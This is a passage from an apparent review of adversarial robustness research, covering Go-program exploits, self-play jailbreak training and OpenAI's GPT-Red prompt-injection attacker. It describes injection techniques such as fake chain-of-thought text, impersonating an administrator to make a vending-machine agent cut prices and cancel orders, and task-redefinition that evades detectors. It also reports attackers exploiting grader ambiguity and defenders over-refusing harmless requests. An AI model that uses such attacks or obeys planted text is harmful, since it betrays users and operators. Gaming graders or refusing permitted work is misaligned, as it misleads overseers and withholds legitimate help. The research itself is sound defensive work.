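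They also made it a weaker player. At 4,096 visits per side, the original KataGo network won 66% of its games against the defended one. This training method traded ordinary strength for robustness, though Go itself may not require that trade-off.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the attack probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for large groups. It would plausibly fail for a ring, since no small patch shows that the ring closes.

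To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch, using only games it played against itself. The program used a vision transformer, an architecture that can relate distant points on the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer had the same weakness. The original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After retraining, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

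The table gives the attackers' win rates for different amounts of search by the defender. The attackers always used 600 visits. The last column compares the computation used to train each attacker, including the earlier versions it started from, with the computation used to train the defender.

| Defender | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
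| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last of the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
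| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The 467% looks odd because the transformer had a short training run of 563 GPU-days. Retraining the existing attacker against it took about 409.

Attacker win rates below 50% are weaker evidence of a flaw in the defender than higher ones. Even a perfect player can lose half its games to another perfect player, so a 42% win rate doesn't prove that the defender plays suboptimally. The evidence in those cases is that the defender loses winning positions through blunders an amateur would avoid, against an attacker with less training and far less search.

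### Why the defences did not generalise

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defenders learned too little from each example. A person who has seen the attack once can learn to capture the stones inside the ring, which works against every version of the attack. The networks saw many examples but learned to handle only similar rings, so a new attacker could win with a variation.

The other explanation is that self-play lacks variety. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with the same habits and weaknesses. If neither copy tries to capture a ring, their games won't reveal that both misjudge rings. The program's way of judging groups can therefore work in almost every game it plays and still be wrong in general. Wang and colleagues make the related point that self-play tends to remove the weaknesses that are easy to find, so those that remain are hard to find through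 self-play.

The evidence for the first conclusion is strong, since the same thing happened with hand-made positions and with nine rounds of live opponents. The case against self-play is more indirect. The transformer experiment makes convolution an unlikely cause, but Tseng and colleagues had no equally strong program trained without self-play for comparison. They accept that deep learning in general could be the cause, and do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested networks that combine convolution with transformers. Tseng and colleagues describe these networks as more robust than purely convolutional ones of similar size, but still vulnerable.

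Both conclusions suggest training against many more kinds of attack, which takes a lot of computation. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore call for ways to produce attackers with less computation, and for methods such as policy-space response oracles that train against a whole population of opponents. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while it is under attack, since all the attacks so far relied on a defender that did not change.

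### Search, cost and newer networks

Letting KataGo search more weakens these attacks but does not reliably stop them. More search reduced the win rate of the new attacker in the nine-round experiment from 81% to 4%, and it roughly halved the success of others. But the original attacker still won most games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. Tseng and colleagues also found that each defender needed more search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat a copy of itself with a fixed search budget, although those attackers are far worse at Go than the copy.

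A better objection is that the attacks take a lot of compute. Two thousand GPU-days are beyond most hobbyists, and Wang and colleagues found that each percentage point of win rate took more compute to gain against the patched networks than against the original. They think it plausible that much more adversarial training would make exploiting KataGo require too much compute to be practical. That would be useful security, but only if attackers didn't find ways to use less compute. The attack on the 2024 network needed only 293 additional GPU-days because it could build on an earlier attacker. A person who has learned the method needs no training compute, and human experts reproduced attacks on the patched networks and on the transformer.

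KataGo has also changed since these tests. Its developers began releasing larger networks in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because their software would have needed adapting. In 2026 KataGo moved to transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That is an improvement in ordinary play, which was never the problem, and the earlier transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that the new architecture fixes the vulnerability. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, based on an interview with KataGo's creator, still lists circular groups among the things that Go programs struggle with. Someone would have to train a new attacker against the new networks to find out how exploitable they are.

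## How robust are language models trained by self-play?

Contests between language models lack the clear rules and reliable judge of Go. Almost any text can be a move, the judge is usually another model, and the defender has to stay useful while it resists attack. Several groups have nevertheless trained attackers and defenders against each other. Their defenders resist known attacks much better than the models they started from, and a few have almost perfect scores. But attackers that were not used in training still got through, in some tests most of the time.

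### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a method developed by Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender. Training begins with 26,000 plainly worded requests, half of them harmful, which the model disguises as attacker and answers as defender. In each role, it first writes out reasoning that the other role never sees.

A judge model called WildGuard decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. As in *MAGIC*, the defender scores points for harmless replies and for choosing correctly whether to refuse, and the attacker gets the opposite score on both. The attacker also gains points if the rewritten request keeps the intent of the original, and loses points if it doesn't. This keeps the defender's mix of harmful and harmless requests balanced. Both roles also gain points for keeping their private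 reasoning separate from their answer.

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks from self-play. A fixed defender never repairs a weakness, so training doesn't push the attacker to find a second one.

The researchers applied Self-RedTeam to five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and two versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, one of which had its safety training removed. The Llama model without safety training improved the most. Its rate of harmful replies to the plain harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test collection, fell from 75% before self-play to 5% afterwards.

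The more informative comparison is with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks, which is close to ordinary safety training. The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. WildJailbreak is a collection of disguised harmful requests. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's replies to GPT-4o's in ordinary conversation.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Preferred to GPT-4o |
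|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 74.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, plus conversation examples | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus conversation examples | 37.2% | 38.1% |

Self-play produced a safer defender than training on fixed attacks, with or without the conversation examples. Those examples, taken mostly from the original model's replies, restored conversational quality but made the defender somewhat less safe, raising the attack success rate from 27.2% to 37.2%. Liu and colleagues treat the version with the examples as their main method. On one other collection of attacks, that version did no better than the defender trained on fixed attacks.

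### High scores in training, lower scores outside it

During training, the defender that faced fixed attacks soon gave harmless replies almost every time. The self-play defender's success rate started lower because its opponent kept changing, but it also ended near 100%. The finished 14-billion-parameter model still gave harmful replies to 37% of the WildJailbreak attacks, even though the plain requests it trained on came from the same collection.

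Attacks that adapt to the model are a harder test. PAIR uses a language model to revise a single prompt repeatedly, and AutoDAN searches for a single prompt by optimisation. X-Teaming uses one language model to plan an attack over a whole conversation and another to carry it out. The table gives the success rates of these attacks, in percent, before and after Self-RedTeam.

| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
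|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

Self-play reduced every attack success rate, but X-Teaming still succeeded against the largest model about two times in three. The safety theorem doesn't rule this out, because X-Teaming attacks over a whole conversation, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem does cover PAIR and AutoDAN, so either training stopped well short of the equilibrium or their successes come from disagreements between the judges used in training and testing.

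Two other groups have since tested Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a baseline for their own methods. The next table compares attack success rates, again in percent, before and after training. WildGuardTest, WildJailbreak and HarmBench contain disguised harmful requests, and DAN contains prompts that ask a chatbot to act as a character without rules.

| Test | Liu and colleagues | *MAGIC* | *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* |
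|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 | 36.5 → 25.5 | 38.6 → 22.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 70.1 → 44.2 | 69.6 → 41.1 |
| HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 36.3 → 23.7 | 31.6 → 16.8 |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 32.7 → 32.3 | 36.3 → 36.3 |
| PAIR | 30.5 → 18.5 | 44.4 → 31.9 | 45.0 → 37.2 |

The three groups broadly agree on the first three tests, but only Liu and colleagues' figures show an improvement on DAN. *MAGIC* and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* used different judges, and the copies of the model they tested may differ from the one in the final paper. Both were also promoting rival methods. Still, the DAN result is a reason to wait for an independent measurement before relying on a particular percentage.

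A model might learn to exploit its judge's mistakes. To check for this, Liu and colleagues trained one model with Qwen3Guard as the judge instead of WildGuard, and it improved at least as much. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from exploiting WildGuard's mistakes, although the two judges may share some.

### Separate attackers and defenders

Both rival methods use separate models for the attacker and defender. *MAGIC* argues that opposite goals pull shared parameters in opposite directions. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which introduces AdvGame, adds that a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is therefore an unsafe defender.

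Separating the roles raises a practical problem because models with safety training often refuse to write attacks. *MAGIC* first trains its attacker on worked examples of 20 ways to disguise a request. For its Llama experiments, AdvGame starts from a copy of the model with the safety training removed.

AdvGame also drops the zero-sum reward, under which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. With that reward, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. Its judge picks the better of two replies, because language models compare replies more reliably than they score them individually.

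On fixed collections of attacks, both methods did very well with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The success rate on WildGuardTest fell from 36.5% to 2.3% with MAGIC and from 38.6% to 1.2% with AdvGame. Attacks that adapted to the finished model were more successful:

| Attack | MAGIC, before → after | AdvGame, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44.4% → 25.3% | 45.0% → 7.2% |
| TAP, which explores a tree of revised prompts | 63.8% → 35.6% | 48.8% → 10.0% |
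| GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters | 43.9% → 11.3% | 61.6% → 25.3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% → 54.7% | – |
| X-Teaming | 94.9% → 85.4% | – |

The two columns come from different test set-ups, so they don't show which method is better. AdvGame's weakest result in the table is against GCG. This is consistent with its training, because AdvGame's attacker writes only readable text and GCG's strings are usually unreadable. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* treats unreadable attacks as out of scope and suggests that a separate filter could catch them.

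The X-Teaming figures look especially bad partly because *MAGIC* counts a harmful request as a success for the attacker if any one of ten strategies works. Counted per attempt, the attacker's success rate fell from 50.7% to 43.0%.

*MAGIC* also played attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Improving the attacker became harder over time, and the paper describes the game as gradually reaching an equilibrium. But X-Teaming broke the finished defender on 85% of requests. The equilibrium was only with the attacker used in training, which changed one prompt at a time and learned from its own results.

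### How much does training the attacker add?

All three groups tested what happens when the attacker stops learning. With AdvGame, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 8.5% for the full method and 16.6% with a fixed attacker, so a learning attacker roughly halved it. Two other design choices mattered more. When the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing two, the rate was 30.8%. AdvGame also generates its training conversations with a running average of recent versions of each model, and without the averaging, the rate was 49.5%.

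In *MAGIC*, the fixed attacker produced a lower rate on WildJailbreak than the full method, 12.7% against 19.8%. But the defender also refused more often. It answered 81% of the harmless requests in the XSTest benchmark, compared with 94.5% for the full method, and its conversation scores fell by about ten percentage points.

Attacks also succeeded 12.7% of the time against a defender trained only on plain harmful requests, with no attacker, but that defender answered only about half of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. The learning attacker in *MAGIC* helped the defender distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and so stay useful. Attack success rates alone don't measure this benefit, and would make *MAGIC* look better off without its attacker.

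AdvGame's Llama defender also answered only 70% of the suspicious-looking but harmless requests in WildJailbreak, down from 99% for the original model.

These experiments support training the attacker, although the benefit varies with the method and is sometimes smaller than the effect of details unrelated to game theory. The models were also small. In 2026 OpenAI published an attempt at a much larger scale.

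### How GPT-Red trains

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI built to find prompt injections that work against its own models. Indirect injections are planted in material that an agent reads, like the emails in the opening example. Direct injections are chat messages meant to override rules from a source with more authority, such as the developer. OpenAI also trained the attacker, to a lesser extent, to get models to give prohibited help.

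GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It then went through about as much reinforcement learning as OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models receive after their initial training. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The system picks a task with its conversation and files, and picks a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses a place where the attacker may write, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside address.
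3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version. The drafts don't count towards the score.
4. Programs and language models check that the final attack keeps to the rules. An attack that breaks them earns nothing.
5. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and completes the original task.
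7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The contest is not exactly zero-sum, because a defender that resists the attack but fails at its task receives less reward, and GPT-Red receives no extra reward for that failure.

The threat model for agents is narrow. GPT-Red can change either a single tool response, such as one search result or the body of one email, or a set of files without special privileges. It can't change files that the defender treats as instructions from its user. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the place where it can write. It can query the defender a limited number of times, and after a query it sometimes sees everything the defender did, along with the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. An outside attacker would rarely have that much information but might control several emails or web pages at once.

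An attacker does much better when it can test drafts on the defender and revise them. In an early experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an untrained attacker broke more cases by revising its attempts than by making the same number of independent ones, and the advantage of revising grew with the number of attempts.

### Why one defender was not enough

In preliminary runs, GPT-Red faced a single defender and often settled on a narrow class of attacks. If one kind of attack keeps working, reinforcement learning makes the attacker use it more often, and the alternatives disappear. A defender can then learn to block that one kind without becoming much safer in general.

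Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including models that were each robust to different types of attack. No single attack works on all of them, so GPT-Red has to probe each defender and adapt to what it finds. To check this, they trained an early version against nine frozen models and tried the attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Many of these attacks failed on the other eight. AlphaStar's league relied on a similar variety of opponents.

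Wallace and colleagues also looked for the cycling that alternating training can cause. On one type of task, they tested attackers from successive stages of self-play against defenders from earlier and later stages. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, so the attacker was not simply forgetting old tricks as it learned new ones. Attackers trained against a fixed defender were good mainly at beating that defender.

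The attacks became more sophisticated as training went on. At first the attacker told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later it imitated the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treated the planted text as its own reasoning and acted on it. Wallace and colleagues call this a fake chain of thought and found that it worked on a wide range of models.

GPT-Red and its defenders are closely related models from OpenAI's own series. In Go, one program misjudged rings of stones, and playing only copies of itself never exposed the error. GPT-Red is less likely to share its defenders' blind spots because it has a separate goal and varied opponents, but a kind of attack that no model in the series would produce could still go unnoticed.

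### GPT-Red against people and working systems

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios, recreated from a public prompt-injection competition in which people had attacked AI agents. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. As an attacker, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without special training or a chance to try its attacks on the defender first. It improved considerably once it could test and revise them, so GPT-Red's lead comes partly from testing attacks on the defender and partly from training.

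Wallace and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general. People may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider, but the test didn't measure this because the competition supplied the scenarios and goals.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation. It pretended to be a trusted administrator to get the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 for sale at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. In a separate test with ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stopped making progress on the harder ones.

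### What GPT-5.6's scores measure

OpenAI used GPT-Red to make GPT-5.6 more robust, but the two did not train together. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red had finished training when it generated the attacks used to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's training is therefore closer to the fixed-attacker experiments, with a far stronger attacker, than to joint training towards an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues argue that fixing either side removes the theoretical guarantee, so their theorem does not apply to GPT-5.6.

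GPT-5.6's results vary a great deal from test to test. The table converts them all to the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red, trying and revising | 0.05% of attempts |
| Indirect injections in the competition scenarios | GPT-Red, trying and revising | Under 4% of attempts |
| Fake chain of thought | Stored attacks from an earlier trained attacker | 4.1% |
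| Strong attacks, datasets and a domain held out of training | Stored attacks | 11% to almost 50% |
| The competition's original attacks | Humans | None |

The 0.05% figure has attracted the most attention. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) contrasts it with the higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. The tasks differ. In the direct tests, a higher-priority rule conflicts with a later message, and the model can follow the rule and disregard the message. An agent that reads an email or a web page has to use part of the content and ignore the rest, which is probably harder.

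The largest improvement was against fake chain of thought attacks. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But this is a single family of attacks that OpenAI already knew about, and GPT-5.1 had never trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker.

Attacks succeeded most often when OpenAI had kept them out of GPT-5.6's training. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each had worked against an earlier defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain and the entire domain of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. The attacks were chosen to be strong or unfamiliar, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary attack would succeed. Still, a large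 share of known, working attacks got through when the model had not trained on them or on anything similar enough.

Some of those failures may be grading errors. Wallace and colleagues say that wrong labels and ambiguous tasks sometimes prevent any model from reaching 100%. Their attackers learned to exploit such ambiguity. In one case the rules banned symbols, and an attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted the Chinese characters as symbols, though a person would probably not have called the reply a breach.

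The scores also aren't directly comparable, because GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, while the figure of under 4% for GPT-5.6 is a share of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the rate for GPT-Red's attacks as the number of successes divided by the number of queries to the defender. Suppose GPT-Red made 25 queries in each scenario and only the last one worked. The rate would be 4%, even though GPT-Red had succeeded in every scenario. A low rate per attempt is therefore compatible with a high rate per scenario, which is the rate that matters to an attacker who can keep trying.

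The result of zero successful human attacks needs a similar qualification, because OpenAI replayed attacks that people had written for other models, and those people had no chance to revise them against GPT-5.6. The only recorded success was a grading mistake, as human inspection showed.

GPT-Red did have that chance, which makes its low success rate better evidence, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In Go, the cyclic attacker stopped winning when KataGo was updated, but recovered after training against the new network. OpenAI's test falls between these two, because GPT-Red could adjust its attacks to GPT-5.6 but had not trained against it. Testing GPT-5.6 after training GPT-Red further against it would measure the remaining weakness more accurately.

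### What improved and what did not

The OpenAI system card also reports tests with known prompt injections. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, resisted all the injections that arrived through connected services such as email. It resisted 91% of a stronger set aimed at search and function calls, up from 42% for GPT-5.1. The cheaper Terra model resisted 94.6% of the stronger set, so the most capable GPT-5.6 model was not the most robust in this test.

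GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve in the same way on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get prohibited help out of a model. In the system card's test of multi-turn conversations, where the attacker probes, adapts and escalates, Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls these results directional because the test is still changing, but they fit a pattern in which Sol improved most against the kinds of attack GPT-Red had trained on most. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images.

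A model can also appear robust because it has become less useful, as the ablations of MAGIC showed. OpenAI says it tested for this and found no loss of ordinary capabilities in GPT-5.6 and no increase in unnecessary refusals that would explain the gains. All of these tests measured the model alone. Wallace and colleagues note that the competition exercise overstates how often a real attacker would succeed, because a deployed system has further safeguards.

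OpenAI itself measured every GPT-5.6 figure given here. Some of the tests use scenarios or attacks that outsiders created, but outsiders can't repeat the most important tests because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves the public dependent on OpenAI's choice of tests and graders. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

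The newer GPT-6 Astra may have narrowed the gap on jailbreaks. In its system card, OpenAI says the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions, and credits new training techniques. It bases this on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing, which included new rounds of attacks by its latest automated attackers. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says Astra also responds more safely to difficult requests from human attackers and refuses fewer harmless requests.

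## Do trained defences survive attackers they have not met?

GPT-5.6 resisted familiar attacks much better than it resisted those OpenAI had kept out of its training. Researchers had found the same gap years earlier in image classifiers. A defence would hold against every attack its developers tried, then fail once someone designed an attack specifically to defeat it.

### Obfuscated gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so a defence can look strong merely because it spoils the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which stop the attacker's search from working but don't remove the changes that would fool the classifier.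 Athalye and colleagues got past six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on attackers set in the original papers.

Suppose a defence rounds its input to the nearest tenth, and the classifier makes a mistake whenever the rounded value is 0.5 or more. The input is 0.42, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.05. Changing it to 0.47 would work, because 0.47 rounds to 0.5. But the gradient at 0.42 is zero, since a tiny step in either direction still rounds to 0.4. An attack that follows the gradient therefore leaves the input at 0.42 and misses the change that would work.

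Athalye and colleagues dealt with such cases by running the defence as usual but computing the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. In the example, this approximate gradient points upwards, and the attack reaches 0.47. Some defences added randomness, which makes any single gradient misleading, so the team averaged gradients over many random draws. Other defences passed the picture through such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. For these, the team rewrote the problem in variables that avoided the chain.

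Under these attacks, the six defences that failed completely classified 0% to 9% of pictures correctly, not counting any adversarial training combined with them.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is probably not working properly: a single-step attack does better than one that takes many small steps, random guessing finds breaches that a gradient attack misses, or an attacker who may change the picture without limit sometimes fails. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs do not cover every case of obfuscated gradients, so a defence can show none of them and still be weak.

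In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, even though each defence's developers had tried to test it with adaptive attacks. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be tuned to a particular defence.

### What adversarial training kept

Two of the nine defences from 2018 did not obfuscate gradients, and both used adversarial training. The classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 labelled 47% of attacked pictures correctly when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Athalye and colleagues found no evidence against the claims made for this defence. The other defence, a variant that needs less computation, labelled 15% correctly at about half that limit.

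The 47% had risen to 74% by 2024, when Bartoldson and colleagues reported results for the same dataset and limit. They used the standard set of strong attacks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers. This progress has held up through years of attempts to break such classifiers, but an attacker still succeeds on about a quarter of the pictures.

These figures also apply only to the kind of change used in training. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the attacker may change each by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing them all by that amount makes a total change of about 1.7, measured as the square root of the sum of the squares. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 makes a smaller total change of 1, but training never includes it because it is about 32 times the limit for one number. Athalye and colleagues note that training on one measure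 of change gives only limited robustness to changes measured in another way.

Adversarial training probably lasted because Mądry and colleagues computed new attacks against the current network throughout training. Each attack used the network's gradient to target its weaknesses at that point, so the network had no fixed list of attacks to learn.

### Twelve defences for language models

Developers of defences for language models mostly went back to testing them against fixed lists of known attacks, or against general-purpose attacks run with little computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve such defences against attackers that adapted to them. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

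The automated attackers all work in roughly the same way. They propose some attacks, score how well each one does against the defence, keep the best and use them to propose more. Nasr and colleagues used three versions:

- a search in which a language model rewrites the most promising attacks
- a language model trained by reinforcement learning on its own successes
- a gradient method, which they found unreliable for text

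For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack they thought most likely to succeed. They also ran a competition with over 500 human participants.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted instructions | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
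| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |

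The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Comparing different attacks on a single defence is more informative. On the same set of agent tasks, known attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the automatic scoring.

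Three of the twelve defences train the model itself on attacks, and all three failed almost completely. Nasr and colleagues compare them to early image classifiers that were trained on weak or precomputed attacks. In their view, only training that keeps optimising the attacks as it goes has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it optimises. Their results therefore don't directly refute self-play, in which the attacker keeps learning. X-Teaming still broke most of the defenders trained through self-play, though they did better than these three.

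Data Sentinel is closer to self-play. Its developers trained a detector with a minimax objective so that it would catch attacks designed to evade it. The detector looks for text that distracts a model from a test task. Nasr and colleagues' attacker learned to write text that redefined the user's task instead, and the detector did not flag it. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. The minimax training had prepared the detector for attacks like those its developers had in mind.

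Knowing how a defence works also helps the attacker. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with a full description. Kerckhoffs' principle assumes that attackers know how the system works, so the 95% figure is the relevant one.

On a selected set of cases, the human participants together succeeded every time, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and fixed attacks never succeeded. The comparison favours the humans because it counts a case as broken if any of several hundred people broke it. But real systems also face many attackers, and only one needs to succeed.

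### When more attacks make a weaker defence

If training on a few attacks is not enough, an obvious remedy is to find more of them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works for prompt injection. It ran two published tools that train a language model to write injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against an agent using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith found working attacks on 69% of the tasks, 7,132 in total. RL-Hammer found them on 33%, 4,282 in total.

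He and colleagues then trained a copy of the agent on each collection and tested both copies on 40 new tasks, using three attacks that neither had seen. One attack was fixed, and the other two could revise their text about 250 times per task. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. Its highest failure rate across the three attacks was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

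They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second training method, in which the agent imitates what it would have done without the attack. They also built their own attack tool, part of a system called PIPETTE. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack broke.

| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
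|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, yet it produced the weaker defence in three of the four rows. In a news report on the study, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) rightly calls this a small test. In two of those three rows, the difference is only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 11 and 19 could be luck, because a gap that large would appear about one time in ten if both agents were equally secure and all the results independent. The experiment shows that a larger collection of attacks does not guarantee a better defence, but it is weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse for training.

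The 40 tasks are also unusually hard for the defender. He and colleagues chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

The imitation rows look better partly because those agents completed fewer ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of them before training, but only 16% after imitation training on PISmith's collection.

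### Thousands of copies of one trick

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith's collection was large but repetitive. Like GPT-Red against a single defender, the tool may have settled on a few methods that worked. For example, it might have learned to claim that the user's task was already complete, then reused that claim across tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool satisfied these features by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

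To test the idea, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They then looked for a short list of basic techniques that could be combined to reproduce all the descriptions. Another language model graded how well the list accounted for a new attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool kept finding new techniques, the score for its list should keep rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell slightly.

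PIPETTE's attack tool uses the same grade as part of its reward. If $E$ is the share of an attack that the known techniques explain, the tool earns a bonus of

$$r = s\,(1-E),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. A working attack that is 90% explained earns 0.1, and one that is 20% explained earns 0.8. The tool updates the list as it goes and keeps the old entries, so it can't collect the bonus by returning to a technique it had dropped. The double oracle method keeps old strategies for a similar reason.

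PIPETTE's score on the unseen attacks rose to about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B. The tool also found more working attacks than the other two, and its collection produced the strongest defence in all four rows. This fits the idea that variety matters, but the collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled them. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that repetition is the only cause, and that nobody has compared the grading model's scores with human judgements.

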